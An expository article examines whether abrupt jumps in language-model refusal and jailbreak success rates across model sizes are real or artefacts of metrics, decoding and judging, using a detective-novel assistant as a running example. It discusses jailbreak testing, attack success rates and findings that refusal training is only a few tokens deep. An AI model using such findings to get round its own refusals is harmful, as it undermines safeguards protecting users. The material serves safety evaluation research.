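# Are sudden changes in refusal and jailbreak rates real or produced by the metric?

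## What refusal and jailbreak rates measure

Companies that offer large language models as assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as for help with a crime. Two percentages describe how well that training holds. The *refusal rate* is the share of responses to a set of requests that count as refusals. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a response counts as a successful *jailbreak*, where a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around the refusal training and obtain harmful help. Developers report such figures in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model, and researchers compare them across models of different sizes. Sometimes the rate barely moves from one size to the next and then changes abruptly. The jump may reflect an abrupt difference between the models, or it may come from the steps that turn their output probabilities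 into a percentage.

### Probabilities and log-odds

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Sampling* picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always produces the same response.

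Suppose a publisher of detective novels trains its assistant never to give away an ending, and a reader asks, "Who killed the lighthouse keeper?" The model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "Sorry" as the first token of its response, 0.15 to "The" and 0.05 to all other tokens combined. Every response opens with "Sorry" under greedy decoding, but about one in five opens some other way under sampling, and most of those go on to name the murderer.

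The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 have a joint probability of 0.684. For a response of several hundred tokens the product becomes tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. For the three tokens above, the sum is −0.22 − 0.11 − 0.05 = −0.38. This sum is the *log-probability* of the text, and reversing its sign gives the negative log-likelihood.

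The *compliance probability* is the probability that one sampled response to a given prompt complies with it. It is the sum of the probabilities of all possible complying responses, which are too numerous to list. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, therefore estimate such probabilities by giving a model the same prompt repeatedly and counting the outcomes. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench. The model refused most of the prompts more than 95% of the time, but the analysis gave a 90% chance that it refused at least one prompt in the set less than 2% of the time. The average refusal rate was higher in a single greedy run than under repeated sampling.

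Probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to compare on a percentage axis, where 0.1% and 1% nearly overlap. The *log-odds* of a probability p, ln(p/(1−p)), spread them out. The log-odds are −6.9 at 0.1%, −4.6 at 1%, −2.2 at 10% and 0 at 50%, so the two tenfold increases between 0.1% and 10% cover roughly the same distance.

### How models learn to refuse

Training on large collections of text teaches a model to use language but doesn't teach it to refuse reliably. Developers add that afterwards, in post-training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the two main stages at OpenAI. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, which raises the log-probability of those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of response that score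 well more likely. For refusal training, the reward depended on whether the model had refused correctly.

Both stages change the probabilities of the model's responses rather than giving it an explicit rule, and whether it refuses can depend on the wording of the request. Yuan and colleagues show that o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

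Partly for that reason, OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5 to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so an unsafe response earns no reward however helpful it is. A model trained this way can answer, refuse and suggest an alternative, or give general guidance that leaves out the dangerous detail. The last option is hard to classify in a count of refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure on difficult everyday requests. This is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy, whether or not it refused.

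### From responses to a percentage

Calculating a refusal or jailbreak rate requires a *judge* to label each response. The judge can be a rule, a trained classifier or another language model. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, uses a rule that searches the first 20 characters of the output for phrases such as "I cannot". *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses written instructions that count a response as a refusal if it offers only a safe alternative, but not if it contains any substantive answer, however many warnings surround it. Suppose the publisher's assistant replies, "Endings are best discovered by reading; shall I suggest a similar book?" The written instructions count this as a refusal but the rule does not, so the choice of judge affects the rate.

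A test could contain the lighthouse question and 199 others like it, each about a different novel, with one response sampled per question. If the judge labels 150 responses as refusals, the refusal rate is 75%. Of the other 50 responses, 30 name the right murderer and 20 name the wrong one or ramble. The assistant has therefore given away 15% of the endings, although it failed to refuse 25% of the requests. The lighthouse question is counted only as a yes or no, which discards the 0.80 behind it. The smallest nonzero rate that 200 single responses can register is 0.5%, which is the test's *resolution*.

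Next the publisher's testers rewrite all 200 questions as jailbreaks, and the assistant gives the right name for 90 of them, so the ASR is 45%. If the testers may try each question up to ten times, they are measuring ASR@10, the share of questions for which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. They also ask 100 permitted questions, such as who wrote the book, and the assistant declines four. Those four are *over-refusals*, so the over-refusal rate is 4%.

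A refusal rate and an attack success rate (ASR) on the same prompts need not add up to 100%, because a weak model can fail to refuse and still give no usable help, as in the 20 wrong or rambling answers. This matters for any comparison across model sizes. If a larger model of the same kind refuses just as often but answers more accurately, its ASR will be higher even though its refusal rate is the same.

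Over-refusal is also a poor measure of safety. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and sorted the responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. They defined the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and the harmful compliance rate as the probability that it responds unsafely to a toxic one. Across the models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). The Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 11.7% of toxic ones on one benchmark, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both rates there. Al Hasan and Biswas used greedy decoding, which gives each prompt one fixed response, so their rates are shares of prompts. Kher and colleagues instead estimate how often a model refuses when it samples.

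Published figures also depend on how the model is deployed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts for which the response did not facilitate the harm. The same model weights scored 94.67% on their own and 99.53% on Anthropic's chat site, where standing instructions precede every conversation. In many of the failures, the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, which a deliberately strict grader marked as harmful.

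Differences between one release and the next can be much larger. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. That is an increase of 2.0 in log-odds, and a second increase of 2.0 would raise the rate only to 98.8%. The difference is almost no evidence about the effect of model size, since OpenAI credits new training techniques. The choice of prompts can also widen such a gap. For one fixed set of jailbreaks in the Astra system card, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts meant to defeat its earlier models, and it notes that those models were expected to score lower.

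Researchers isolate the effect of size by comparing models within a *model family*, a set of models of different sizes that one developer built and trained in a similar way. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of safety, security and privacy, does this with the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. It treats the models in each family as similar in architecture and post-training and different only in size.

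### Emergent abilities

The idea that a property can appear abruptly as models get larger came to this field from research on abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and concluded that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a plot of performance against scale, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it.

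One example of a sudden change comes from an arithmetic test that includes three-digit addition. Models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA family jumped at 68 billion. A flat curve before such a jump can mislead forecasts. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause and proposed a different design. Google's later PaLM model kept the same general type of design as GPT-3 and beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters.

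Wei and colleagues thought the thresholds could vary between models. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model performed above chance where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not, perhaps because of better training data. They also noted that scoring could contribute to the jumps. An exact-match metric gives no credit for a nearly right answer, and on six tasks they found that the model's loss (its average negative log-likelihood on the correct answer) improved at sizes where the headline score was still near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue.

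They extended the worry from abilities to risks, and named inadvertent deception and producing harmful content among the behaviours that might appear only in future models. The idea may not apply directly to refusals, because most of their evidence concerns abilities that nobody had trained for directly, whereas developers train refusals on purpose. A change in the training recipe between two model sizes could therefore produce a jump unrelated to scale.

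### Sharp is not the same as unpredictable

The definition contains two claims, which *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) calls sharpness and unpredictability. The paper attributes most such jumps to the choice of metric. Sharpness describes the shape of a curve, while unpredictability concerns what someone could have predicted after seeing only the small models.

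A refusal rate can rise steeply and still be easy to forecast. For example, four models, each ten times the size of the one before, might have log-odds of −6, −2, 2 and 6 of refusing some request. Their refusal rates would be 0.25%, 12%, 88% and 99.75%. On a percentage axis, refusal seems to switch on between the second model and the third, but a straight line through the log-odds of the first two predicts the third exactly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a similar result from real training runs. It follows the formation of induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. An internal precursor predicted when they would appear in each run, with a correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of 975 training steps. This shows that an abrupt change can be predictable within a training run, though forecasting across model sizes is harder.

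A smooth curve can also mislead a forecaster. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target as a power law in model size, with a separate exponent for each risk. When these terms are added together, the term with the smallest exponent can dominate among small models, while the term with the largest exponent dominates at larger sizes. The total bends upwards without any jump, so a fit to the small models underestimates the growth. In the paper's toy simulation, a fit to the observed sizes gives an exponent of 0.91, which looks manageable because effort grows more slowly than model size, but the fastest-growing risk under correction has an exponent of 1.15.

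Small models are cheap to train and test, so developers would like to use them to predict how a model a hundred times larger will respond to harmful requests before they build it. Al Hasan and Biswas give some hope that this is possible. They found that refusal and compliance were more stable within model families than between them, although they had too few models per family for the difference to reach statistical significance. However, Canale points out that alignment has no scaling laws as well established as those for loss, and that published trends differ in direction from one risk to another.

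A real jump would be impossible to predict from small models, because they would show no sign of it beforehand. If the scoring produces the jump, a finer measurement of the same small models should detect signs of it.

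## The argument that emergent abilities are produced by the metric

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a researcher can make an emergent ability appear or disappear just by changing the metric, while keeping the task, model family and outputs the same.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from the loss on a single token, which is the negative log-probability of the correct token. Across many kinds of network, researchers have found that average loss falls roughly as a power law as models grow. For a model with N parameters,

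loss(N) = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. With α = −0.5, for example, a model four times as large has half the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only as an illustration, since any loss that falls smoothly would serve.

Undoing the logarithm gives p, the probability of getting the token right:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α).

As the loss falls towards zero, p rises smoothly towards 1.

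Now suppose the model has to add two numbers whose sum has five digits, with one token per digit. *Exact match* gives 1 point only if every digit is right. If each of L tokens is right with probability p, independently of the others, the expected score is p^L. *Token edit distance* counts how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Ignoring insertions and deletions, its expected value is about L(1 − p). For L = 5 the two metrics give:

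| Probability per token (p) | Loss per token | Exact match | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

At p = 0.5 the model gets half the digits right, but its exact match score is so low that it looks almost unable to add. Scoring by edit distance gives partial credit for the correct digits.

Under the power law, the exact-match score on L tokens equals exp(−L(N/c)^α). On a logarithmic axis of model size, this is the one-token curve shifted to the right, because a model needs L^(1/|α|) times as many parameters to reach the same score. With α = −0.5 and five tokens, that factor is 25. The shifted curve is no steeper on this axis, but it stays near zero at sizes where a one-token test would already show progress.

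*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, gives the example of an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks also require several things to go right at once. For example, a judge might count a jailbreak as successful only if the publisher's assistant reveals the murderer, the method and the motive.

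Exact match is nonlinear but changes continuously with p, while other metrics are discontinuous. Multiple Choice Grade, for example, gives 1 point if the model puts the most probability on the correct option, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question asks which of two suspects is the murderer, and the probability on the correct one rises from 0.49 in one model to 0.51 in the next. The grade goes from 0 to 1. The *Brier score*, which for a two-way question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct answer, only improves from 0.26 to 0.24.

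### Too few questions and too few models

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent jumps mainly to a nonlinear or discontinuous metric, and also to having too few test questions and too few large models.

Having too few questions matters most when exact-match accuracy is already low. At p = 0.2, a model gets a five-token answer right about once in 3,100 attempts, so it scores zero on 97% of 100-question tests. At p = 0.4, the model is far better and its expected score is 1%, but it still scores zero on more than a third of such tests. A researcher who sees only zeros may conclude that the model lacks the ability.

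Having few large models to test makes it hard to see the shape of the rise. In March 2023 OpenAI offered outside users four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next, so a gradual improvement between those two would look like a single step. Wei, who led the original emergence paper, replies to critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He grants that the curve might look smooth with enough models in between, but points out that scores below the threshold would still be flat, and extrapolating them would not predict the rise.

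The mix of questions can also produce a jump. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a total score over easy and hard questions can stay level and then climb suddenly. Suppose three models of increasing size score 80%, 60% and 60% on the easy half of a test and 0%, 20% and 60% on the hard half. Their total scores are 40%, 40% and 60%, although scores on the hard half rose at every step.

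### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on the GPT-3 family, whose arithmetic was one of the best-known examples of emergence. They gave the four models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size.

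Generating more test questions gave a finer measure of accuracy. Every model in the family then scored above chance, even on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of emergence that requires the ability to be absent in smaller models.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) are not convinced by this argument in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They note that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that the claimed match with the mathematical model is only visual, with no statistical test. They also object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic skill. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one token away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. This objection weakens the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues less, because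 they needed a metric that follows the error rate per token.

Another objection is that the results from the larger test are plotted on a logarithmic accuracy axis, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. Berti and colleagues regard that rise as a jump whatever the axis. The two sides are partly answering different questions. The larger test shows that the small models had some ability and that it grew with size, but the rise to nearly 100% is still large for someone who needs correct sums.

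### Counting jumps across a benchmark

Most other models with claimed emergent abilities were closed to outsiders at the time, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If the abilities were real, they reasoned, a jump on a given task should appear under every reasonable metric. To find candidates, they used an *emergence score* from earlier work:

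emergence score = sign(i_max − i_min) × (max y − min y) / √median((y_i − y_(i−1))²).

Here y_i is the performance of the i-th model in order of size, and i_max and i_min are the positions of the best and worst results. The numerator is the full range of performance, and the denominator is the size of a typical step from one model to the next. The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst result does. A steady rise across four models scores 3. The score is high when most steps are tiny and one is large.

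At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence on this score. Because a high score only suggests a jump, the paper also used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand. These abilities fell under 4 of the 39 metrics, and Multiple Choice Grade and exact match accounted for more than 92% of them. That share partly depends on how often BIG-Bench used each metric, but the benchmark often scored one task in several ways, and the other metrics rarely showed a jump.

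The emergence score can miss jumps that most people would recognise. According to Berti and colleagues, the survey counted a case as emergent only if it scored above 100, and they suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might reasonably qualify too. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Dividing the range of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of 8.5, below even their looser limit of 20.

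The score is also very sensitive to noise among the small models. Results of 1%, 1.1%, 1.2% and 90% give an emergence score of 890, while 1%, 4%, 2% and 90% give about 30, although the final jump is almost the same. The formula uses the models' order by size but ignores how far apart the sizes are, so a jump between two models of nearly equal size counts the same as one across a hundredfold gap.

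Anyone who searches a large benchmark for jumps will find some by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations near a million, but these figures multiply to 88,000. Even if noise produced a convincing jump in only one of every thousand combinations, there would be about 88 false discoveries.

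BIG-Bench had published the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, so Schaeffer and colleagues could change the metric directly. They used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, and the jumps disappeared. This test is direct but small. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks and note that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump under the original metric either.

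### Jumps made on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reported emergent abilities in image models, so they set out to create some. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. They then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off. For some cut-offs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear abruptly as the networks got larger.

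Two other experiments imitated exact match. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily when each image was scored separately. The same kind of improvement looked like the sudden appearance of an ability when a network earned a point only for classifying three images in a row correctly. Networks that read handwritten digits showed a similar effect when they had to get six, eight or ten digits all correct to earn a point.

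These experiments show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump in several kinds of network. They cannot show that the metric produced any particular jump in a language model. They are still a useful warning about safety scores, since a jailbreak judge can apply a cut-off, as the image metric does.

### Assumptions behind the formula

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent and that a constant error rate per token is "empirically false". The approximation comes from using a single average p for tokens and questions of different difficulty. The independence assumption matters less for a single question, because the probability of a whole answer is always the product of its token probabilities.

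Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gets all five digits right on 90% of questions and all five wrong on the rest. Its average per-token accuracy is 0.9, so p^L gives an exact-match score of 59%, but the actual score is 90%. Its average edit distance is 0.5, which matches L(1 − p) because that formula doesn't depend on independence. p^L does, so it can exaggerate how far exact match lags behind per-token accuracy.

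The accuracy of newer models departs from p^L. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, such as multiplying numbers and reversing lists. A constant, independent error rate did not fit the results well, so they propose a formula with correlated errors. In this formula, accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then falls as a power of task length, which is slower than geometric decay. The formula fitted nearly every case but failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because that model used different methods for different lengths.

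Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a departure in the opposite direction. They asked models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families to keep a running total over many turns, without writing out their reasoning first. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. The drop was faster partly because the models made more errors once their earlier errors were in the text before them. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

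Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that a few decisive tokens determine whether a long output is correct. The right exponent may therefore be the number of decisive tokens rather than the length of the answer. The probability that a 500-token text with three such tokens is correct would then behave more like p³ than p⁵⁰⁰.

This means nobody can calculate from the average loss alone how sharp a given jump should look. A score near zero still doesn't mean a model has no ability, because any all-or-nothing metric hides partial progress.

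The argument also assumes that loss on the task falls smoothly. Scaling laws describe average loss over large amounts of text, and loss on a single task can follow a different curve. Wei shows a kink in the loss itself on a task of transcribing phonetic symbols, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tipping points that remain when performance is measured with the Brier score.

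The claim is about how to score a fixed set of outputs, so it doesn't cover jumps caused by a change in the training recipe.

### How far the conclusion reaches

In their list of limitations, Schaeffer and colleagues write that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages" and deny having shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also accept that some jumps might come from a real break in the power law. Their wording was stronger in the preprint of May 2023, where they concluded from their mathematical model that the choice of metric creates emergent abilities. In the same passage of the published version, they say only that it can explain them.

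A news article from Stanford's AI institute HAI, *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), went further, quoting Schaeffer as saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support that, because they rescored existing models and nobody used the small ones to forecast a large one's performance. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper was "not the full story", because some jumps remain on one-step predictions and continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

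Wei argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little use. Partial credit is also of little use for many safety failures. If a publisher's assistant gives away a story's ending in one conversation, the publisher is harmed even if the underlying probability of that failure changes smoothly. The all-or-nothing score describes this harm, and the continuous score is useful mainly if it gives earlier warning.

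Exact match magnifies small errors in a forecast. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will get each token right with probability 0.99, but the true figure is 0.98. For a 100-token answer, p^L is 37% using the forecast and 13% using the true figure. For many tasks, nobody knows in advance which steps' probabilities to multiply. Wei and colleagues saw loss improve in small models, but that didn't show at what size the headline scores would rise.

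## From a model's probabilities to a refusal rate

Under exact match, one wrong token makes the whole answer count as wrong. A refusal rate also scores each response as all or nothing, but the judge doesn't compare the response with a fixed text. "Sorry, I can't reveal the ending" and "I'd rather not spoil it" both count as refusals, so no particular token is required. This difference affects how much of the argument about emergent abilities applies to refusal rates.

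### Sampled rates are linear

Suppose a tester samples one response to each of M prompts, and the model complies with prompt m with probability c_m. Each response counts as 1 with probability c_m and as 0 otherwise, so its expected value is c_m. The expected share of complying responses is therefore

(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_M) / M,

which is the average compliance probability. Sampling ten responses per prompt estimates the same average more precisely. Kher and colleagues point out that if the judge's labels are themselves random, these probabilities describe the model and the judge together.

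If the average compliance probability rises by one percentage point, the expected compliance rate also rises by one point, regardless of the starting value. Exact match lacks this property, so the p^L argument of Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't apply directly to a sampled refusal rate. If a sampled refusal rate jumps by much more than sampling error while the judge and settings stay the same, the average compliance probability has jumped too.

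### Greedy decoding adds a threshold

Many published rates come from greedy decoding rather than sampling. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) call greedy decoding the "dominant setup" in jailbreak research, although deployed chatbots usually sample. Under greedy decoding, each prompt adds either 0 or 1 to the count, whatever the model's probability of complying.

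Suppose the publisher of detective novels builds its assistant in five sizes, and the log-odds that the assistant reveals the lighthouse murderer fall by 2 from each size to the next. We simplify the response to a single choice between refusing and complying, so greedy decoding picks the more probable option.

| Model | Log-odds of compliance | Compliance when sampling | Compliance under greedy decoding |
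|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 3 | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 100% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | −3 | 5% | 0% |
| 5 (largest) | −5 | 0.7% | 0% |

The sampled compliance rate falls fastest between models 2 and 3, by 46 points, because a given step in log-odds changes a percentage most when the percentage is near 50%. Greedy decoding makes this a 100-point fall. It also hides later progress, since the greedy rate is zero for both models 3 and 5 even though the sampled rate falls by a factor of 40 between them. Multiple Choice Grade has the same flaw.

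A setting called *temperature* allows for choices between these two methods. It divides the model's raw token scores before software converts them into probabilities. In a two-way choice, this divides the log-odds. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while values near 0 approach greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.3, compliance in the example would fall from 97% in model 2 to 3% in model 3, but at a temperature of 2 it would fall only from 62% to 38%. Two laboratories using different temperatures could therefore test the same five models and disagree about whether refusal appears suddenly.

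Greedy decoding understates compliance on prompts where the model's probability of complying is below 50% and overstates it where that probability is above 50%. Most models with refusal training refuse most harmful requests, so understatement should be more common. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) sampled 1,024 responses to a harmful query from each of three models, Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. For all three, the sampled responses had a higher average toxicity score than the greedy response.

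Newer models show the same weakness, at least at extreme settings. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 prompts, then resampled the prompts each model had refused under greedy decoding at a temperature of 2. On average, 92% of the new responses were still coherent refusals, ranging from 84% to 98% across models. A refusal under greedy decoding can therefore correspond to quite different probabilities of compliance.

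However, sampling doesn't always raise measured compliance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds each. Full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at the highest temperature (1.0). Larsen suggests that some of those responses were too incoherent to address the request, and a judge can easily mistake such responses for safe ones.

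Even at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of the prompts received different labels across the five runs. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the processors' arithmetic and to inconsistent judging. A prompt close to the threshold could change labels for either reason, so one changed label between two model sizes is weak evidence that the models behave differently.

### Averaging over many prompts

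A test set usually smooths the step. Suppose the publisher uses 200 questions, in five groups of 40. In the smallest model, the groups have log-odds of compliance of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and all of them fall by 2 with each increase in size. One group crosses zero with each increase, so greedy compliance is 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% across the five models. Sampling gives 94%, 79%, 60%, 40% and 21%. Individual questions still flip abruptly under greedy decoding, but they flip at different sizes, so the two methods nearly agree.

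If all 200 questions had the same log-odds as the lighthouse question, the greedy rate would drop from 100% to 0% in a single step, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't make the drop more gradual. The slope of a greedy curve therefore depends on how widely the prompts' crossing points are spread, as well as on how quickly the model changes.

Real test sets may be closer to the second case than their size suggests. Beyer and colleagues complain that AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and XSTest, a set for measuring over-refusal, consist mainly of prompts with repetitive structure and straightforward content. Larsen's results show that prompts on the same subject can also behave alike. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses received the same label. Of 112 copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, but none of 15 requests about self-harm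 were. A test of mostly copyright requests would therefore have many prompts near the threshold, and a small change in the model could change the results for many of them together.

Researchers can also introduce a threshold after sampling, by counting the prompts that a model refuses reliably. If "reliably" means more than 95% of the time, the lighthouse question first counts as reliably refused at model 4, where the refusal probability is 95.3%. The jump then falls between models 3 and 4, although with greedy decoding the same models showed it between models 2 and 3.

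Such counts are still useful because an average doesn't show how prompts differ. An average compliance probability of 10% could mean that a model complies with each request 10% of the time, or that it always complies with 10% of the requests. Kher and colleagues found differences between prompts when they compared two OpenAI models on 80 ordinary prompts. On average, the judge preferred each model about half the time, but it preferred the first more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts, and the second just as often on about 20 others.

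### The first few tokens

Treating a response as one choice is a fair approximation for many chat models, because the first few tokens largely determine whether they refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The rest of a refusal mostly follows from its opening. Qi and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no refusal training, and it gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its response with the first few words of a refusal, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. They then compared the token probabilities of the chat and base models along a set of harmful answers and found much larger differences at the first few tokens than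 later on.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. Lyu and colleagues gave two base models the start of a refusal or of a harmful answer, and measured the probability of each next token. It rose sharply after the first few tokens in both cases. Training changes a token's probability least when the model already expects that token, so refusal training mainly affects the opening. Their proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain, but the measured probabilities were only around 0.5, which they consider high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would fit.

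There is a strong reason not to treat the tokens of a refusal as independent. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long. If a model had an independent 1% chance of switching to compliance at every token, it would complete that refusal only 4% of the time. Yet Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful responses to the 330 requests when nobody tampered with them. The relevant exponent in p^L is therefore much closer to 1 than to 325, which fits Arbuzov and colleagues' argument that a few tokens determine the outcome. For such a model, the sampled refusal rate should change with model size about as smoothly as the probability that a response opens with a refusal.

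Researchers can estimate the probability of refusal without generating a full response. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a model's refusals and converts the sum into log-odds. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses the token probabilities at the first ten steps of a response to estimate the risk that the response will be unsafe.

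The log-probability of a refusal phrase is an imperfect proxy for refusal, even when a model starts most of its refusals with that phrase. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), about 88% of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals matched the opening "I can't", but the phrase's log-probability ranked a random refused prompt above a random answered one only 76% of the time (chance would be 50%).

The greedy threshold also depends on how responses begin. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that "I" opened the large majority of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its other responses, which most often began with "The" (31%) or "To" (28%). If the same shares held for a single prompt and every refusal began with "I", greedy decoding would choose "I" once the refusal probability passed about 24%, because "I" would then be more likely than "The". Model 2 in the example, which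 complies 73% of the time when sampled, would then refuse under greedy decoding, and the jump would move to between models 1 and 2. Because refusals tend to share an opening while compliant answers vary, greedy decoding can make a model look safer than it would if judged by the majority of its sampled responses.

Refusal training can affect more than the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that made unsafe tokens less likely throughout the response. Between positions 20 and 100, its average suppression of these tokens was 2.7 times that of a standard method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the decision whether to refuse to a later token, after the model has written an assessment of the request.

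In reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, refusal also tends to be determined later. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four of these models on 1,946 prompts, generating five chains of thought per prompt and five final responses per chain. Responses to the same prompt varied much less in compliance when they followed the same chain. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation among responses that shared a chain was only 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1.

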